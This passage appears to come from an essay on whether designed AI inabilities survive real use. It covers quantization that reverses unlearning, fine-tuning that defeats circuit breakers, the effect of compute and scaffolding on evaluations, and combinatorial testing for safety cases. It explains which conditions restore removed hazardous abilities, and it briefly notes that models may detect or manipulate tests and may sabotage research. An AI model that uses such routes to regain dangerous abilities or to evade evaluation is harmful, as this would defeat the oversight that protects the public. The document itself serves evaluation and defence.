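| Model | Targeted articles, full precision | Targeted articles, 4-bit | Other articles, full precision | Other articles, 4-bit |
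|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| Trained without the targeted articles | 33.1 | 36.0 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
| Unlearned, older method | 28.9 | 50.1 | 34.2 | 47.7 |
| Unlearned, 2026 method | – | 28.3 | – | 32.8 |

The model in the second row is the closest to a filtered model, and compression hardly changed its score on the targeted articles. It scored 33 without having been trained on them, presumably because some answers are easy to guess or share words with the correct ones. A score in the low thirties therefore indicates no knowledge of the articles.

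By this standard the older method worked at full precision and failed at 4 bits. Compression also raised the model's score on the other articles from 34.2 to 47.7, almost exactly the score of the compressed original. It had reversed the unlearning as a whole, including the damage to performance on those other articles. The 2026 method held at 4 bits, but its model scored only 32.8 on the other articles, much lower than the model that had never seen the targeted ones. Wang and colleagues had similar success with other pairings of methods, which scored between 28 and 34 on the targeted articles.

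One older method, which did nothing to protect other knowledge, also kept the model from recovering the targeted articles at 4-bit precision. The model scored zero on them because the method had destroyed its knowledge of the other articles too. An evaluator who tested only for the unwanted knowledge would have rated the method a complete success.

These experiments show that an ordinary step in deployment can unintentionally restore knowledge that a model's developers thought they had removed. They tested memorised articles and novels, mostly in models of about 7 billion parameters, so a dangerous skill might not return in the same proportion. Retraining a model without the unwanted material avoids the problem, but *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) calls this computationally prohibitive for modern language models. Developers who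 want the more durable kind of inability have to decide on it before they train the model.

### Further training

Further training can reveal a hidden ability or supply an absent one, depending on the text. O'Brien and colleagues tested both possibilities. When they trained their models on unrelated Wikipedia articles, the filtered models gained no knowledge of hazardous biology, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Circuit breaking had only hidden the knowledge, while filtering appears to have kept it out of the models. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could likewise weaken a safeguard based on suppression, even if none of those documents concern the dangerous subject.

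The researchers also trained the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, the full length of the experiment. Earlier safeguards, applied to finished models, typically failed within several hundred steps.

The 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the 550 billion used in the models' original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to train a model for 100 steps could probably continue for thousands. They think the shortage of good training text would be a larger obstacle. The public dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a truly dangerous dataset would need rarer expertise. They did not measure how text quality affects relearning.

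It is still uncertain how much more durable filtering is than unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues found filtering more than ten times as durable as safeguards applied to finished models. In the medical experiments of *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a model filtered token by token needed 13 times as many tokens as an unlearned model to catch up with an unfiltered one, but a model filtered by document needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents, so the figures to compare are more than 10 and 1.5. The two studies used models of different sizes, covered different subjects and compared filtering with different safeguards. Both found filtering more durable, but a developer could not use either factor in a safety case for a different model.

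In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied a much more capable model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous material out of the original training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Before the release, the company's researchers trained one version of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computation.

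In biology, the extra training raised several scores substantially. The released model scored zero on one set of long-form questions because it refused to answer them, but after the training it exceeded the human expert baseline. Much of that ability was already in the model, hidden by refusals. The researchers attributed most of the improvement in biology to the end of refusals and to a web browser, which added ability the model lacked on its own.

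The model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, despite training data aimed at that skill. Overall, it performed below o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the threshold in either field.

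The extra training did little for cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of the model completed a simulated network attack without hints. Refusals could not explain these poor results, because the original model had never refused the tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and trouble with tools. The inability was real in August 2025, but nobody had designed it, and later models improved in these areas.

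The study gives less support to partial filtering. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced, and found similar biology scores. Halving gpt-oss's biology data seems to have had little effect, since a model can still learn most of what a large literature contains from half of it. The comparison is indirect because the models differed in other ways, but it is consistent with the large gap that O'Brien and colleagues found after removing nearly everything on their subject.

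OpenAI had a commercial interest in finding its model safe to release, but the researchers disclosed reasons they might have underestimated the model, including small training sets and simple supporting software.

### Computation at use

Extra computation lets a model plan, check its work and start again, though it adds no facts to the model. A model that fails a test with little computation may therefore have an ability that it would show with more. The evidence here comes from general-purpose models, not models built to lack the tested skills, so it bears more on claims of inability based on failed tests than on inabilities created by design.

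In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks. They gave the models much larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain over the usual budget on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Tested budget, tokens | Average gain, percentage points |
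|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Computation may still matter on the two software benchmarks despite their small gains, because their usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the institute's work, reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. In medical conversations, by contrast, scores barely changed with a budget about 600 times the usual one.

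Cybersecurity, the most safety-relevant field in the study, showed some of the clearest gains from larger token budgets. On 71 short exercises, all ten tested models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. About 8% of the exercises had no successful attempt that used fewer than 10 million tokens. AISI also tested models on a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

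AISI expresses the overall effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated cybersecurity horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. An inability argument based on the smaller budget would have understated the horizon by a factor of about seven.

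Older models gained less from a larger token budget. On the simulated attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, stopped improving well before the limit of 100 million tokens, apparently because it had reached the end of its ability. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was still improving at that limit. A budget large enough to show that one model lacks a skill may therefore be too small to show the same of its successor.

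Some of the measured gains depend on how the researchers scored the tests. In the cybersecurity tests, they told the models whether each attempt had succeeded. An attacker can often find this out too, by seeing whether the break-in worked. But on the expert questions, a task counted as solved if any of a model's many answers was correct, even when the model could not tell which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks.

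AISI's explanation is that computation helps most where a model can check its own work. The biology results in the gpt-oss study fit this. Wallace and colleagues had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, but scores on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting did not improve. More answers do not help if the model lacks the knowledge or cannot run the experiment that would settle the question.

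### Tools and test setup

The software around a model can make an even larger difference than its budget. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports results for the same model in two setups.

In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down, and its best score was 62.7%. The best score rose to 99.9% in a setup that preserved the model's private reasoning from one step to the next and summarised long conversations. Neither setup gave the model any hints about the games, so the model already had the ability and the standard setup had hidden part of it. Reaching the higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

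The setup also determined how much reasoning effort mattered, which OpenAI's models let users set at several levels. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score varied from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the level. In the adapted setup, it was at least 96.7% at every level, even with reasoning turned off. An evaluator who varied only the effort in the standard setup would have found a large effect but still underestimated the model's best score by more than a third.

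OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test software discarded the model's reasoning and cut off old parts of the conversation, which partly explains why the model struggled to learn as it played. OpenAI preserves its models' reasoning both in training and in its own products. The testers had measured a real property of the system, but in a different state from the one that mattered, as the staff at Chernobyl did when they measured the power coefficient near full power.

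OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize ran its own tests and now publishes results for both setups. It keeps the standard setup because a common, minimal interface allows fair comparisons between companies. That is a good reason for a ranking, but a safety case should use whichever setup brings out the most ability, among those that users could plausibly build. By November 2026 ARC Prize listed a score of 100% for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

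ARC Prize also tried a third setup, in which GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own programs. The model built maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Hidden ability is hard to distinguish from supplied ability here, because the environment supplied only a place to run code and the model wrote everything else.

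### Two conditions at once

Most of these experiments changed one condition at a time. O'Brien and colleagues tested models with both filtering and circuit breaking, and each safeguard covered the other's weakness. Filtering still worked after further training, and circuit breaking still worked when the prompt contained the answer. But when the researchers combined the two conditions, training the models further and also putting the answer in the prompt, none of the safeguards they tested worked, alone or together.

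Testing the doubly protected model under each condition separately would have supported a safety case, much as separate measurements at new and old RBMKs had made each fault look tolerable. The two conditions are likely to occur together in practice, because a company that trains a model on its own documents will often also connect it to a search tool.

Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss both further training and a web browser, and it still stayed below the threshold. They did not train it on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, and they acknowledged that doing so might have increased its abilities further.

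## How can a designed AI inability be checked across its whole range of use?

A developer cannot test every possible use of a model. It can list the conditions that might restore a missing ability, and then test the model in well-chosen combinations of them:

1. State the operating regime in which the model must lack the ability.
2. List the conditions in that regime that could change the ability, and the settings each can take.
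3. Test the extreme settings, then combinations of settings.
4. Record where the data end, and treat everything beyond as unknown.
5. Repeat the tests when the model, its tools or its users change.

Reactor operators do something similar when they measure a coefficient in its least favourable state and measure it again as the fuel burns.

### Stating the regime

For engineers who build automated vehicles, the equivalent of the first step is to define the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they intend the driving system to work, such as on motorways in dry weather below a certain speed. Madala, Do and Avalos-Gonzalez (2021) wrote that assuring the safety of an autonomous vehicle requires a thorough analysis of this domain.

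A carmaker can exclude snow from an automated driving system's operating regime by making the system hand over control or stop when it snows. An AI developer cannot exclude a condition just by telling users to avoid it, because someone who wants the dangerous ability has a reason to create that condition. The model's operating regime therefore has to include everything users can do that the developer cannot technically prevent. A vehicle also has sensors that detect rain, but a model has no dependable way to detect that someone has compressed it or trained it further.

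"Answering customers' questions" is too vague a description of a model's operating conditions to test against. A usable description specifies the numerical formats the model will run in, the tools it can use, the most computation it may spend on a task, whether customers can train it, and who those customers are.

### Five conditions and 324 combinations

Suppose a company has filtered dangerous virology out of a model's training data and wants to know whether the model will still lack that ability whatever customers do with it. The company lists the five conditions researchers have found to matter and picks a few settings for each.

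| Condition | Settings |
|---|---|
| Information in the prompt | None; abstracts; full papers on the subject |
| Numerical precision | 16-bit; 8-bit; 4-bit |
| Further training | None; unrelated text; text on the subject |
| Tokens per task | 1 million; 5 million; 10 million; 50 million |
| Software around the model | Chat only; a tool for running programs; a full agent with memory |

The number of combinations is 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 324.

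The simplest plan is to start from a baseline, here the first setting in each row, and change one condition at a time. That takes 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 12 tests, but it leaves many combinations untested, even combinations of just two settings. There are 102 ways to pair a setting of one condition with a setting of another, and these 12 tests cover only 54 of them. For example, no test combines full papers with the largest token budget.

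Testers can cover all 102 pairs with the same number of tests by changing several conditions at once, a method called combinatorial testing. At least 12 tests are needed, because there are 12 ways to pair a prompt setting with a token budget, and each test can include only one.

Covering every pair can still miss a failure that needs three conditions together. Suppose the ability returns only if someone has trained the model on the subject, put full papers in the prompt and allowed 50 million tokens. In one set of 12 tests that covers every pair, four tests combine two of these conditions:

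| Information in the prompt | Further training | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Full papers | Text on the subject | 1 million |
| Full papers | Text on the subject | 10 million |
| Full papers | Unrelated text | 50 million |
| None | Text on the subject | 50 million |

No test combines all three settings, so the ability never appears and the company wrongly concludes that the model lacks it. The 12 tests cover 120 of the 324 possible triples of settings (the number of full combinations also happens to be 324). Covering every triple would take at least 36 tests, and 45 are enough.

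The Chernobyl accident also needed three conditions together: old fuel with few absorbers, low power, and control rods almost all withdrawn.

### How many conditions does a failure usually need?

Between 1999 and 2004, NIST researchers studied how many conditions had to occur together to cause a software failure. Most failures needed one or two, and progressively fewer needed three or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this the interaction rule. If no failure needs more than four conditions, testing every combination of four settings will find the same failures as testing everything. NIST warns that testing pairs is not enough and recommends covering combinations of four to six.

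The evidence comes from a small number of programs. Kuhn, in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, lists studies of medical devices, a browser, a server, a NASA database, network security and an aircraft collision-avoidance module. The most complex failure in each involved four to six conditions. Kuhn calls the data "certainly not conclusive", and researchers had planted the errors in the collision-avoidance module. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites other investigations in which testing every pair could find 50 to 97% of faults. Given that range, a company cannot assume that testing pairs will be enough for its own system.

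In the virology example, covering every combination of four settings would take at least 108 tests, and covering every combination of five would take all 324 possible tests. A company that followed NIST's advice would therefore run at least a third of them.

Adding a condition to the list costs less than adding settings. According to NIST, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to

vᵗ × log n

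where n is the number of conditions, v the number of settings for each, and t the number of conditions that testers want to cover together. If t is 3, doubling the number of settings multiplies the tests by eight. Doubling the number of conditions from 5 to 10 multiplies them by only about 1.4. Testers can therefore afford to include conditions that seem unlikely to matter, such as the language of the prompt.

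The interaction rule may not hold for AI models. Kuhn (2016) observed that the number of conditions behind software faults follows a similar pattern to the number in a program's branching statements, which determine what the program does next. Programmers seldom write a branch that depends on many variables, which may be why few failures need many conditions. A neural network has no written branch for "4-bit and trained on virology", so this explanation does not apply to it. Kuhn also noted that the rule does not specify which values to test. A company that tests a model at 4-bit precision learns little about how it will behave if a customer compresses it to 3 bits.

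### What can 300 failed attempts prove?

A conventional program usually gives the same output each time it receives the same input, but a language model often does not. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) warns that testing each combination once may therefore be inadequate. The number of trials needed depends on how rare a success the company wants to rule out. If the model succeeds at a rate p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is

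(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true success rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no success in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if none of the 300 trials succeeds, the company can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%.

That bound applies only to the combination tested. Suppose the company instead picked a random combination for each of the 300 trials, and the ability always appeared in one of the 324 combinations and never in the others. There would be a 40% chance that no trial used that combination.

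The trials also have to be independent, so 300 attempts at one task provide little evidence about other tasks in the same field. And a model must not be able to solve the tasks by luck. A model with no knowledge gets about a quarter of the answers right on a four-choice test, so testers have to compare its score with chance instead of looking for zero successes.

A 1% success rate may still be too high. Someone who can try 100 times and recognise a correct result would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

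Testing every combination 300 times would take 97,200 trials. If each trial used its full token budget, the model would process about 1.6 trillion tokens, three-quarters of them in trials with the 50-million-token budget. Few companies would pay to do this for every model, so the order of testing matters.

Testers should start with the conditions most likely to bring out the ability: training on the subject, full papers, the largest budget and the full agent. If the model fails there, it will probably fail with less help. That assumption is risky for numerical precision, because compression weakens most abilities but can restore knowledge that developers tried to remove. Testers should therefore run these conditions at all three precisions, which takes 900 trials and is a reasonable first stage before the tests of combinations. If the ability appears, the company has to find out which conditions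 it depends on.

### Where the data end

The results need to show which combinations the company tested and which it only assumed to be safe. The RBMK's designers never stated that their coefficient data stopped at half power.

If an AI model's score is still rising at the largest setting tested, that is a clear sign that testing stopped too early. AISI found that recent models' cybersecurity scores were still rising at the largest token budgets it tested. If the company in the example saw the same pattern, it could claim that the model lacked the ability at up to 50 million tokens, but it would have no basis for a claim about 100 million.

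OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applies part of this reasoning. The company treats the abilities it draws out of a model in a one-time effort as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. When it accepts a risk, it also records the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its justification. For a designed inability, that record would include every untested combination that customers could reach.

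### When do developers test again?

The leading developers' safety policies still include inability arguments. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind accepts the risk of any model that reaches none of its capability thresholds, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm. That conclusion depends on the latest assessment, so what prompts the company to reassess a model matters.

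The table compares this policy, published in April 2026, with OpenAI's policy and the July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

| Developer | Regular review | Events that prompt a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A check for material changes in ability after a post-training run | A new frontier model, or a later version whose new abilities could undermine the earlier justification |
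| OpenAI | A decision every six months on whether to update the report on its most capable models | Further training that materially changes abilities, riskier uses or integrations, a serious incident |
| Anthropic | A risk report every three to six months | Public release of a significantly more capable model, or an internal model that poses significantly greater risks |

OpenAI includes new uses and integrations among its triggers, which could cover a newly added search tool. Google DeepMind accounts for tools in advance by testing models with the scaffolding and extra computation it expects others to use. It checks later versions partly with general benchmarks, and those scores might barely change if a model regained one narrow ability. However, the company says it may also run lighter versions of its tests for dangerous abilities.

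All three companies decide for themselves what counts as a "material" or "significant" change. American reactor operators have less discretion because their rules set numerical limits and deadlines for a measured coefficient. A company that had mapped its tests as a grid could use a firmer rule, because any new numerical format, training service, tool or token budget moves the system to a different combination of settings, and the company can check whether it has tested that combination. A new model starts with no data. New customers may have skills or documents that call for new settings.

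Regulators have begun to require some of this. California requires developers to publish a transparency report for every new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. In the EU, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to consider a system's architecture, the software integrated with the model and the computation available when it runs. The code also calls for lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life, according to the law firm Kennedys.

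Testing more often does not help if each round is less thorough. In an October 2024 review, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). It had also finished one round three days late, and it then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

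### Enforcing a narrower regime

A company that cannot test the whole grid can shrink it by restricting how the model is used. If it runs the virology-filtered model only at 8-bit precision, offers no further training and stops every task at 10 million tokens, 3 × 1 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations remain. Testing each one 300 times would take 8,100 trials, a twelfth of the original number.

Software has to enforce these limits because people can break a written rule, which is all that the RBMK's lower limit on the reactivity margin was.

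How far a developer can enforce limits depends on where the model runs. In a hosted service, the developer keeps the model on its own computers, and users only send inputs and receive outputs. If the developer releases the model's weights (its parameters), users can run their own copies.

| Condition | Hosted service | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | The company chooses it | Users can compress the model |
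| Further training | The company can refuse it or screen the data | Anyone with enough computing power can do it |
| Tokens per task | The company can set a cap | Only users' hardware limits them |
| Software around the model | The company can withhold its own tools | Users can build any tools they like |
| Information in the prompt | The company can screen it | Users can remove any screening |

A developer can include a filter with a released model, but users can delete the filter. A licence can forbid certain uses without making them impossible, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. The developer therefore has to test the widest plausible range of use before release, because it cannot narrow that range afterwards. Wallace and colleagues attempted part of this when they trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it.

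Limits on a hosted model have gaps too. A user can write a program that searches the web and pastes the results into the prompt, so withholding a search tool does not keep documents away from the model. Users can also get around a token cap by splitting a task across several sessions or accounts. The company can control precision and training fairly reliably, but it should test the model with prompts and amounts of computation well beyond its nominal limits.

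Screening can cover part of what remains. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans for four layers of protection: access controls, real-time classifiers that check prompts and answers, slower monitoring for threats, and rapid response to newly discovered bypasses. A safety case that depends on these layers includes a control argument as well as an inability argument, so the company needs evidence that the controls work. Anyone who stole the weights could avoid all the hosted limits, because they could run the model at any precision, train it further and skip the screening.

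If neither testing nor enforcement covers the regime, the company should stop relying on the inability alone. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but said that ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it liked. Instead of relying only on that judgment, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

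A developer that wants to release a model's weights has fewer alternatives. It can withhold the weights, release a less capable model, or argue that the ability would do little harm because people can already get it elsewhere.

### Are a model's inputs too varied for this to work?

The comparison with reactors may make the task look easier than it is. Power, coolant flow and temperature vary continuously, and known equations connect them, so engineers can estimate what happens between two measured points and calculate which state is worst. A model accepts any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, and no equation predicts a model's response to one prompt from its response to another. Each of the 324 combinations includes all of those prompts, so it is impossible to test everything.

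NIST sees a similar problem in self-driving cars and other autonomous systems, which have to work in an enormous range of environments. It calls existing coverage measures "terribly inadequate" for many of the challenges in assuring such systems.

The contrast with reactors is somewhat overstated. The RBMK's state depended on the depths of 211 control rods and on the distribution of xenon, and its designers got the curve for the loss of coolant badly wrong even though the equations were known. But better computer models later let specialists calculate how the reactor would behave in states nobody had measured, and AI evaluators have nothing comparable.

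The best reply is that an inability argument does not have to cover every prompt separately. An unusual wording may get an answer from a model trained to refuse, but no wording can bring out a fact that the model never learned. So the conditions that matter are mostly the information, training, computation and tools available to the model, which testers can list. For each combination, they can test a sample of prompts and have a red team search for unusually effective ones.

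This reply is strongest when the filtering was thorough. If the filter left remnants of the subject in the training data, or if unlearning merely hid the knowledge, an unusual prompt might still draw it out. A sample also represents only the population it comes from, and *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* points out that inputs in use may differ from those in testing. Attackers make this worse by looking for the rare prompt that a random sample would miss. Anthropic also warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

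The list of conditions is open-ended as well. "Full papers on the subject" is one setting in the grid, but it covers countless possible documents, some far more useful to an attacker than those the testers chose. The testers may also have left out a condition, and no number of trials would reveal the omission. In *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) claim only that such testing "can add confidence" in autonomous systems.

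A company that hosts its model can partly make up for an incomplete list by monitoring how people use the model. If customers start combining it with a new kind of tool, the company can restrict access while it adds that setting to the grid and tests it. A developer that has released the weights may learn of the new combination only after someone has used it to cause harm.
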